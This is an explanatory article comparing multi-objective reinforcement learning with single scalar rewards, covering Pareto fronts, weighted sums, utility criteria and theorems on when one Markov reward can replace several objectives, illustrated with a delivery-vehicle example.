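# Several weighted rewards or one: multi-objective reinforcement learning compared with a single scalar reward

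## What are rewards, weights and Pareto-optimal policies?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward that scores what just happened. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots, elevators, power systems and, more recently, the refinement of chatbots. In most of this work the reward is a single number, called a scalar reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead uses one number for each thing the designer cares about, and treats how to combine them as a separate decision.

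A self-driving delivery vehicle is an agent whose state might include its position, the parcels still on board and the traffic around it. Its actions are to steer, accelerate, brake or turn into another street. The agent learns by searching for a good policy, which is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy draws the action at random from those probabilities.

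The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the past affects the future only through the present state. A Markov reward depends only on the current step.

An agent that cared only about its next reward would drive badly, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over time:

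G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Discounting favours reaching a goal sooner and keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. A task of known length, such as one delivery round, can use γ = 1, which applies no discount.

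Traffic varies, so the same policy earns different returns on different days. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the ways a run might go. With a scalar reward, that value is a single number, so for any two policies, either one has the higher value or they tie. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) also states a theorem for the ordinary discounted problem with a scalar reward: at least one of the best policies is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Neither property is guaranteed when the reward has more than one component.

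### Rewards with several components

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in that its reward function returns a vector, with one number for each objective. A manoeuvre that gains the vehicle some time but brings it too close to a cyclist might earn +1 for speed and −2 for safety. The components add up separately, so the return and the value of a policy are vectors too. Two objectives are enough for most of what follows, though real problems can have many more. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) mentions an analysis with about seventeen objectives for buying a single military tank.

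Suppose the vehicle has exactly three policies, all deterministic, and each policy's returns don't vary between runs. Higher returns are better on both objectives.

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A, fast roads at the highest speed allowed | 10 | 0 |
| B, a moderate route and pace | 4 | 4 |
| C, back streets at a crawl | 0 | 10 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Policy A scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, B scores 4 on both, and C scores 0 on speed and 10 on safety. None of the three dominates another, because in each pair the policy with the higher speed score has the lower safety score.

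A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other available policy dominates it, so A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. A fourth policy worth (3, 4) would not be, because B is equally safe and faster. The Pareto front is the set of values that the Pareto-optimal policies reach, here the three points (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Roijers and colleagues apply the term to the policies themselves, whereas *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on training with several objectives at once, reserves "Pareto front" for the values and calls the policies the "Pareto set".

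Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which other policies are available. If the operator could toss a coin each morning and run A on heads and C on tails, the average result would be (5, 5), which is better than B on both counts, so B would no longer be Pareto-optimal. Whether this is acceptable depends on the task. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment at random may be inappropriate even if the average results are excellent. Unless the text mentions the coin toss, the vehicle has only A, B and C.

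Pareto dominance rules out policies that nobody should want, but it doesn't rank the policies that remain. To choose one policy from the Pareto front, someone has to decide how much speed a given gain in safety is worth.

### Weights and utility functions

The commonest way to say it is a weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation. The designer gives each objective a weight, multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results:

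weighted value = w₁ × speed + w₂ × safety

A weight set is a group of weights that, by convention, are positive and sum to 1. With weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, A scores 7, B scores 4 and C scores 3. If the two weights are swapped, C scores highest, but B doesn't score highest under any weight set.

In some settings the weights have a plain meaning. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine where different policies yield different amounts of several minerals. The natural weight for each mineral is its price per kilo, which makes the weighted sum proportional to the mine's revenue.

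Weighted sums also have a technical attraction. Weighting a total gives the same answer as weighting each part and then adding, so the designer can apply the weights to the reward vector at every step:

w · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = w · r₀ + γ(w · r₁) + γ²(w · r₂) + …

On the right-hand side, each step's reward vector becomes a single number, so any standard algorithm for scalar rewards applies.

A utility function, written u, is any rule, linear or not, that turns the values of all objectives into one number. A weighted sum is one example. The operator of the vehicle might instead use the smaller of the two values as u. A and C then score 0 and B scores 4, so B is best. Another operator might multiply the two values, which gives 0 for A and C and 16 for B.

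Most work in the field assumes only that the utility function u is monotonically increasing, meaning that a gain on one objective with no loss on any other never lowers the utility. No dominated policy can then have higher utility than every policy on the Pareto front, so it is enough to search the front for the best policy.

This formulation uses the reward vector to record what happens and the utility function to represent what the user wants from it, whereas a scalar reward combines the two. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case with one objective and a utility function that returns its input unchanged.

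### Averaging before or after the utility

Once chance enters, a utility function leaves a further choice open: whether to average the outcomes first and then apply u, or to apply u to each run and then average. The two orders give two criteria, in which E[…] stands for the average over runs and each r is a reward vector:

Scalarised expected return: u(E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …])

Expected scalarised return: E[u(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)]

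The right criterion is scalarised expected return when the average over many runs matters to the user, and expected scalarised return when each run has to be good on its own.

The coin toss between A and C shows how much the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return can differ. Let u be the product of speed and safety. The average outcome of the coin toss is (5, 5), so its scalarised expected return is 25, compared with 16 for B. But every day ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the product of either pair is 0, so the expected scalarised return of the coin toss is 0, while B still gets 16. Roijers and colleagues work through a similar example. They said at the time that they knew of no work on multi-objective decision processes that used the second criterion, although a patient who goes through a treatment once plainly cares about that one outcome. Hayes and colleagues use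 the example of commuting. A commuter with a relaxed employer can let early days make up for late ones, but one who is fined for each late arrival cannot.

The two criteria can differ only when u is non-linear. If u is a weighted sum, they always agree, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third possibility, applying u to the reward vector at every step and then summing. They compared all three on a made-up scheduling problem in which three workers of unequal skill share three tasks of unequal toxicity for 30 days, and the reward vector records each worker's dose. Training on expected scalarised return produced a rotation that held all three workers near the monthly limit but sometimes breached the daily one. Training on scalarised expected return protected two workers but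 sacrificed the least experienced. With the step-by-step version, workers mostly stayed on the tasks that suited their skill. This is a toy problem with three training runs per method, and each criterion had its own learning algorithm, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms. Still, the schedules differed as one would expect from the definitions.

With a non-linear utility, the agent may also need to remember past rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In the second step, the agent chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The utility is the smaller of the two totals, calculated separately for each run. An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the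 other one and ends every run at (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state repeats the first reward half the time, for a utility of 0 in those runs and an average of 2 overall.

Unlike in the scalar case, the current state alone does not contain all the information the agent needs. The agent can instead use an augmented state, which combines the environment's state with a record of the rewards collected so far.

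### Three designs

In practice, designers who face several objectives have three broad options, which differ in when somebody settles the trade-off.

The simplest approach is to use one reward with fixed weights. The engineer chooses the weights before training and gets one policy. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual process for building such a reward, in which the engineer assigns numbers to good and bad events, trains the agent, watches what it does, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until the behaviour is acceptable. For the vehicle, the engineer might choose weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the vehicle would then use the same policy on every street.

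Another option is to keep several sets of weights and choose among them according to context. A context is a feature of the situation, such as the place, the user, the task or the phase of the work. The vehicle might put a weight of 0.9 on safety outside a school and 0.4 on an empty motorway. Roijers and colleagues describe two traffic-light controllers from 2010 that used a similar approach, changing their objective with the state of the roads. They were designed to reduce stops when traffic flowed freely, waiting times at medium load and queue lengths in congestion. The agent still maximises one number at any moment, but the way that number is calculated changes with the context.

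The remaining option is for the algorithm to compute a set of policies and for someone to choose from it later. Ideally this is a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. Roijers and colleagues give two reasons to want one. Sometimes the weights become known only later, as when a transport system must trade travel time against pollution and the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. At other times nobody can specify the weights. Their example is a committee deciding on a new train line that would speed up a city's transport but spoil a beautiful view. People find it easier to choose among real alternatives than to say how much of one objective they would give up for another in a hypothetical exchange. The vehicle's operator would see (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) and could choose B. Vamplew and colleagues note that this also moves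 the decision from the developer to the user.

These categories can overlap. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of multi-objective agents, sorts methods by whether they learn one policy or many, and it allows either a user's preferences or the demands of a context to determine which of the many is used. A system can therefore implement context-dependent weights by choosing from a set of policies computed in advance.

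Some researchers hold that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar reward. This is the "reward hypothesis", which Murphy quotes from the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Others, including Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that a single number cannot express some of the trade-offs people want, and that agents built around one are more likely to do harm.

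## When can several objectives be replaced by one reward?

A single reward can usually replace several objectives if the designer only needs it to lead to the same best policy. If it also has to rank all the other policies in the same order, a Markov reward can do that only when the designer's rule for combining the objectives amounts to a weighted sum.

### The same best policy

A single reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. In each state, the reward is 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. Following the policy gives a total reward of 0, and any departure lowers the total, so the policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) use this construction in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* to show that matching a best policy of this kind is close to trivial. It would make policy B the best choice for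 the delivery vehicle, although no weighted sum of speed and safety does.

However, the designer must know the best policy before writing the reward, and finding that policy was the agent's job. The reward also fits only one environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward suits all of them.

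Random policies are harder to match with a single reward. An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic best policy, so a Markov reward can never make a random policy the only best one. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a toy problem in which a constraint also produces such a policy. The problem has one state and two actions. The first action gives −1 on the main reward and 1 on a secondary reward, and the second gives 0 on both. The agent must maximise the main reward while keeping the average secondary reward at one half or more, so it should take the first action exactly half the time.

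If the two rewards are added together with a weight on the secondary one, no weight makes the agent prefer the policy the designer wants. If the weight is below 1, the agent never takes the action that lowers the primary reward, so it breaks the constraint. If it is above 1, the agent always takes that action and gives up twice as much primary reward as it needs to. At exactly 1, the rewards cancel and every policy scores 0, so the desired policy is optimal but tied with all the others.

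A designer may also want to accept several policies and reject the rest. Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two actions and two states that the agent alternates between. The acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat a single action are also optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward captures "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

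Abel and colleagues measured how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly all settings some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It rose when the acceptable policies only had to beat the unacceptable ones and didn't also have to be equally good. Designers don't pick policies at random, so the exact shares are a poor guide to practice, but the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases.

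### The same ranking of all policies

Skalse and Abate think that the ranking of policies matters more than the best policy, because finding the best policy is often impossible in a complex environment. Training a robot typically ends with an imperfect policy, and the reward determines which imperfect policies the algorithm favours. The reward built for policy B ranks these badly because it subtracts 1 for every departure from B, whether the vehicle takes a harmless detour or runs a red light.

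They therefore treat a multi-objective task as a rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on the k objectives. They keep the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as they were, and ask when one Markov reward gives the same ranking. Their Theorem 1 is that if any such reward exists, then this one works:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

Here R₁ to R_k are the rewards for the separate objectives, s is the state, a is the action, and the w's are fixed weights. The weights may be zero or negative because the theorem also covers unreasonable rules.

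The proof describes each policy by its visit counts, meaning how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value under any Markov reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so every value is a linear function of the counts. Suppose a single reward reproduces the ranking. Two policies that score the same on all k objectives tie under the original rule, so they must also tie under the single reward. Its value can therefore depend on the counts only through the k original values. Skalse and Abate extend this from the counts that policies produce to the whole flat space containing them, because a small change in a policy's probabilities can move its counts a little in any direction within that space. The single reward's value is then a linear function that depends only on k other linear functions,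 so it must be a weighted sum of them.

That last extension needs policies that randomise. If the vehicle really has only A, B and C, a reward of 16 for completing B's route and 0 for the others exactly reproduces the ranking by speed times safety. The designer would again have to work out the ranking first. The theorem also assumes one discount factor for all objectives. Pitis and colleagues showed in 2022 that when the discount factors differ, even a plain sum can require memory.

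A single reward can replace some non-linear formulas. For example, cubing a weighted sum of the expected returns changes the policies' scores but not their order. Skalse and Abate discuss four rules that a single reward cannot replace, except in special cases where there is nothing to trade off.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | By safety, with speed used only to break exact ties | Speed is constant, or ranks policies exactly as safety does or exactly in reverse |
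| Max-min | By the lower of the two values | The same objective is the lower one for every policy |
| Counting thresholds | By how many objectives reach their thresholds | Every threshold is met by all policies or by none |
| Maximising under a constraint | By speed if safety reaches a floor, otherwise by safety | All policies reach the floor, none exceeds it, or speed and safety rank policies alike |

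The coin toss between A and C shows why no single reward can replace three of these rules. Its average outcome is (5, 5), and under any single reward its value is halfway between the values of A and C. Under max-min, A and C score 0 and the coin toss scores 5. With a threshold of 4 on each objective, A and C each reach one threshold and the coin toss reaches both. If the rule is to maximise speed with average safety of at least 5, A is ruled out, C has a speed of 0 and the coin toss has a speed of 5. All three rules rank the coin toss above both A and C, which no single reward can do.

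Lexicographic order fails because no finite weight on safety is large enough. Suppose the operator runs A on 60% of days and C on 40%. The average is (6, 4), which equals B on safety and beats it on speed, so the mixture wins. If the operator shifts the odds slightly towards A, the mixture becomes a little less safe than B and must lose, although it is still faster by 2. For any finite weight on safety, a small enough shift leaves the mixture ahead in the weighted sum.

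A single Markov reward cannot replace max-min over average returns because it gives the agent no reason to randomise in the right proportions. Skalse and Abate suggest a different intuition, that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. That is true when the designer applies max-min to each run, but they define it over averages, where the agent doesn't need memory. As Szepesvári explains, for every policy with memory there is a memoryless one, possibly random, with the same discounted visit counts and so the same expected return on every objective.

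The theorem is about exact agreement. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by approximating one of these rules with a single reward, a question that may matter more in practice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate point out that their result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group of people with different preferences over a set of outcomes, and asked how to form one preference for the group. The theorem has three conditions:

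1. Each person ranks lotteries over the outcomes by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
3. If every person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, then so is the group's.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In reinforcement learning, the people correspond to objectives, the outcomes to complete runs of the agent, and the utilities to returns.

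Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof of Theorem 1 because Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and allowed every possible lottery over them. An agent may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those runs. Harsanyi's theorem can fail under those conditions.

The comparison shows that someone who rejects weighted sums has to reject at least one of two conditions, that the overall ranking follows expected utility or that only the averages on the separate objectives matter. The remaining condition, on individuals, can't be the one to reject because the returns satisfy it automatically.

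### Five axioms for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences, without assuming any rewards. A history is the full record of what an agent has observed and done up to some point. A policy in a given environment produces a lottery over histories, meaning a set of histories with a probability for each. The designer's goal is a preference between such lotteries, and Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a reward can represent. They use five axioms:

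1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, this remains so when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion, and the reverse holds too. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
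4. Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step.

The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some utility function u exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries. In terms of u, temporal indifference is

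u(t followed by X) − u(t followed by Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)]

where t is the added step. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let Y be that empty history. Writing r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own, the equation becomes

u(t followed by X) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(X)

This is the usual formula for a discounted return, the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward of this kind can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms.

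The two-state task from Abel and colleagues violates the temporal indifference axiom because whether an action is good in one state depends on which action the agent took in the other. The axiom allows an earlier step to shrink the gap between two continuations, but not to reverse their ranking.

Without temporal indifference, a single reward still exists, but it needs memory. Define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility:

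r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Over a whole run, these changes add up to the final utility minus the utility of the empty history. The utility of the empty history is the same for every policy, so the expected sum of r ranks policies in exactly the same order as expected utility does.

Memory doesn't help if independence fails. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows such a failure with an agent that chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. The goal is to maximise the average main reward while keeping the average secondary reward at 0 or above.

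| History | Main reward | Secondary reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let X be a coin toss between RL and RR, with averages of 0.5 and 0. Let Y be LL for certain, with 1 and −1. X is better because it meets the constraint and Y doesn't. Then mix each half and half with RR. The mixture containing X has averages of 0.25 and 0.5, and the one containing Y has 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the one containing Y is better because its main reward is higher. This reverses the preference, which independence forbids.

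The reversal happens because the constraint applies to an average. The chance of RR adds a surplus of secondary reward to that average, which can offset the shortfall from LL. Whether LL is acceptable therefore depends on what else could have happened.

The same task can break continuity. Let Z be a coin toss between LR and RR, with averages of 0 and 0. It meets the constraint, so it ranks below X and above LL. But any mixture of X and LL with even a small chance of LL breaks the constraint and ranks below Z, while X alone ranks above it, so no mixture is exactly as good as Z. (Bowling and colleagues use RR in place of LL here, but by their own table RR meets the constraint.)

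The four rules that Skalse and Abate examined also differ in which axioms they satisfy. Max-min on averages satisfies continuity but breaks independence, as the coin toss shows. Lexicographic order on averages satisfies independence but breaks continuity, because no chance of a gain in speed makes up for even the smallest loss of safety. Bowling and colleagues mention that Melvin Hausner extended expected utility to several dimensions in 1953 by dropping continuity.

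### What this means for the two return criteria

Expected scalarised return applies the utility function to each run's return and then averages the results, so it is an expected utility over histories. A single reward that can depend on the history can therefore represent it, whatever the shape of the utility function.

In Vamplew and Foale's two-step problem, each step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the utility is the smaller total. Suppose the agent's single reward is the increase in utility at each step. The first step earns 0 because the smaller total is still 0. If the agent then collects the other kind of reward, the totals become (4, 4) and it receives 4. If it repeats the first kind, the totals become (8, 0) or (0, 8) and it receives 0. Maximizing this single reward therefore maximizes the utility.

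The reward depends only on the totals before and after the step, so adding the running totals to the state makes the reward Markov again. With discounting, the state must also include the number of steps taken.

A Markov reward on the original state generally can't represent a nonlinear utility of the return, even with one objective. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns differ only by scale and a constant. So no Markov reward has a return equal to, say, the logarithm of another reward's return, and a designer can't produce ordinary caution about risk that way. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one path and so already records the history.

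Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe the standard problem as maximising the expected value of a linear function of total reward, which known algorithms solve approximately in time polynomial in the size of the decision process. Adding running totals of the rewards to the state can make that process very large, so solving it can still take a long time.

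Scalarised expected return is different because it averages the returns before applying the utility. If the utility is speed times safety, A and C both score 0, but the coin toss between them scores 25. Under any single reward, however much memory it uses, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of A and C. A reward that ranks A and C equally, as this utility does, must therefore rank the coin toss equally with both, so no single reward can reproduce this ranking.

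The same holds for every utility function that ranks average outcomes differently from any weighted sum, provided the agent can mix its policies freely enough for the difference to show. Scalarised expected return depends only on the averages, so it satisfies Harsanyi's third condition. If it were also an expected utility, then by his theorem it would be a weighted sum.

The theorem does not apply to expected scalarised return either, but for the opposite reason. Expected scalarised return is an expected utility, but it can assign different values to policies with equal averages. A policy that scored (5, 5) every day would have the same averages as the coin toss, but its utility would be 25, while the coin toss would have a utility of 0.

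### Are the axioms reasonable demands?

One interpretation of these results is that the axioms describe rational goals, so any goal that a single reward can't express is confused. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to evidence of human irrationality, arguing that people may behave inconsistently while pursuing a goal that can still be stated consistently.

The following example gives a good argument for independence in one-off decisions. Suppose the operator ranks policies by scalarised expected return and prefers the coin toss, at 25, to B, at 16. The coin lands on heads, so the operator should run A. But if the operator recalculates at this point, A scores 0 and B scores 16, so the operator switches to B. The same happens on tails. An operator who recalculates therefore always ends up with B, despite having preferred the coin toss.

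Penalising variance causes a more serious problem. Suppose an agent maximises its average return minus three times the variance. An even chance of 1 or 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25. A guaranteed 0 scores 0, so the agent turns down the gamble even though it could never end up with less than 0. Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty as a failure of temporal indifference that an augmented state can repair. This repair works for the best policy in their example, but a variance penalty also breaks independence in general, and memory can't repair that.

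Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, are less willing to require every goal to obey the axioms. On independence, they cite the Allais paradox, in which many people choose a sure prize over a gamble but reverse their choice when the same extra risk is added to both options. They conclude that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. That is too broad, because an agent can be cautious and still satisfy independence by maximising the expected value of a utility function that flattens out at high returns. Independence excludes objectives that depend on the gamble as a whole, beyond the utility of each outcome.

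An operator may reasonably care about average speed and average safety over many days, whereas the case against the coin toss assumed that only one day counts. Over many days, heads and tails can both come up, so a day of A can make up for a day of C. If the operator tosses the coin each day for N days and multiplies the two averages at the end, the expected product is 25 × (1 − 1/N), which is 0 for one day, 12.5 for two and about 24.2 for thirty.

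This is an expected utility over one long history of N days, so it satisfies independence, and a single reward with a memory of all N days can represent it. For fleets, factories and other systems that run many times, the conflict between scalarised expected return and the axioms may therefore come from defining the history over too short a period. This defence of scalarised expected return doesn't apply to a patient who has one course of treatment.

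*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows how much a designer can gain by giving up independence. Miura calls a policy acceptable if its value on every component of a vector reward reaches a threshold. In the two-state task that no single Markov reward can express, one action earns (0, 0) and the other earns (1, −1). The thresholds are 2 and −8, so the first component must total between 2 and 8, because the second is its negative. At a discount factor of 0.9, never taking the second action gives 0 and always taking it gives 10, so both policies fail. The two acceptable policies give about 4.7 and 5.3.

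More generally, Miura proves that a vector reward with thresholds can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from a set of unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. A single reward with one threshold can do this only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visit counts as a mixture of unacceptable ones. In the two-state task, a coin toss between the acceptable policies gives the same visit counts as a coin toss between the unacceptable ones, so one reward isn't enough.

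Miura notes that such sets of policies can violate independence. However, the result only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, without ranking them. It may also need as many reward components as there are unacceptable policies, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding the rewards.

Completeness may also fail. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice. A person who can't rank two options is not necessarily indifferent between them. An operator who is indifferent between A at (10, 0) and C at (0, 10) should prefer A if its speed rises to 10.1. If the operator still has no preference, they have no ranking of the two, and any single reward would impose one.

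Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to know what the axioms commit them to and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, though they don't propose abandoning rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 of these, including multi-objective reinforcement learning, by what they can express.

Incomparable values are a good reason to keep the objectives separate while people are still deciding, but someone still has to decide. Pareto dominance is an incomplete ranking of this kind. It leaves A, B and C unranked, but the vehicle can follow only one of them on a given morning. Once someone has chosen a deterministic policy, a single reward can make it optimal, but that reward can't represent the fact that the person had no view on how the alternatives compared.

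## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach?

An operator who wants policy B cannot get it by weighting speed against safety. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the three policies score:

A: 10w

B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

C: 10(1 − w)

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the better of A and C always scores at least 5 and beats B. B is still Pareto-optimal when A, B and C are the only choices.

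### Dents in the Pareto front

A graph with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis shows why. Policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its slope. With equal weights, the line drops by one unit of safety for each unit of speed. Maximising the weighted sum means sliding this line outwards, without tilting it, as far as it can go while still touching an available policy.

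B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5, 5), so the front has a dent at B. No straight line can touch the bottom of a dent from outside, so when the sliding line reaches B, at least one of A and C is still ahead of it. Tilting the line only changes which of the two it leaves last.

*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997), a paper on optimisation in general, is a common reference for this argument. Das and Dennis explain geometrically why weighted sums find points on all parts of the front only if the front is convex, a fact they already called "well-known". They minimise their objectives, so for the vehicle, where higher is better, this means a front that never bends inwards.

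Das and Dennis also explained why evenly spaced weights tend to produce unevenly spaced policies, even on a front without dents. A weight set selects the point where the front has the matching slope, and the slope may change faster along some stretches than others. Suppose the vehicle could drive at any speed x from 0 to 10, and the best safety available at that speed were 10 − x²/10. This front bulges outwards everywhere. The weighted sum is highest at x = 5w/(1 − w), capped at 10. As w rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the chosen speeds are 0.6, 1.3, 2.1, 3.3, 5, 7.5, 10, 10 and 10. Three of the nine weight sets give the same policy, and none gives a speed between 5 and 7.5.

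Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that combining the objectives into one number is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies. They wanted systems to produce a set of solutions that approximates the Pareto front.

### What changes when policies can randomise

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the dents do not occur in a very common setting, with finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, and policies that may choose actions at random but depend only on the current state. They prove that the expected returns such policies can reach from a given starting state form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two reachable points is also reachable. The same holds for an average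 over random starting states.

For the vehicle, the even mixture of A and C, at (5, 5), fills the dent. B is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so a weighted sum loses nothing by ignoring it. (On a single trip the mixture may still be unacceptable, because that trip is either A or C.)

Tossing a coin before departure to choose between A and C averages their returns. A policy without memory can achieve the same average, even though it has to randomise afresh in every state. It does so by choosing each action in proportion to the average of A's and C's visit counts, described in the previous section, for that action in that state. If A reaches a junction nine times as often as C does, the new policy does what A does there nine times out of ten. Its visit counts are then exactly the average of A's and C's, and so are its returns.

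Lu and colleagues first proved convexity in a different way, but they point out that it also follows from these visit counts, which researchers on constrained decision processes had studied since the 1980s. They also credit Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz with a similar result from 1995 for policies that can change over time. Multi-objective researchers had nevertheless treated the reachable set as irregular for more than a decade. Lu and colleagues cite the surveys by Roijers and by Hayes as examples.

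Because the reachable set is convex, every point on its Pareto front is optimal for some set of weights. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a line (or a plane, with more objectives) that has the whole set on one side. At a point on the Pareto front, the slope of that line gives the weights, some of which may be zero. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that strictly positive weights are enough in this setting, because the reachable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

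The same geometry appears when the agent minimises long-run average cost without discounting. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can represent the best policy for any strictly increasing utility of the averages, so two are enough when the objectives are speed and safety.

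### Small changes of weight, large changes of behaviour

A policy can be optimal for some weight set and still be practically impossible to obtain with those weights. Once mixtures are allowed, the vehicle's Pareto front is the straight line from A to C. A speed weight above 0.5 selects A, and one below 0.5 selects C. At exactly 0.5, every policy on the line scores 5, so the weighted sum doesn't favor the even mixture. Moving the weight from 0.499 to 0.501 raises speed from 0 to 10 and lowers safety from 10 to 0.

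Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a decision process that has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Whatever the agent does, it has an even chance of staying in its current state or moving to the other. The discount factor is 0.5, and the rewards are as follows.

| State | Reward for a₀ | Reward for a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| s₁ | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

Since the actions don't affect where the agent goes next, the values are easy to work out. An agent that starts in s₀ collects 1.5 times its average reward in s₀ plus 0.5 times its average reward in s₁. The four deterministic policies therefore have these values, where w is the weight on the first objective:

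| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Value from s₀ | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | a₁ | (4, 8.5) | w below 1/6 |
| a₀ | a₀ | (6.5, 8) | w between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| a₁ | a₀ | (12.5, 2) | w above 1/2 |
| a₁ | a₁ | (10, 2.5) | none |

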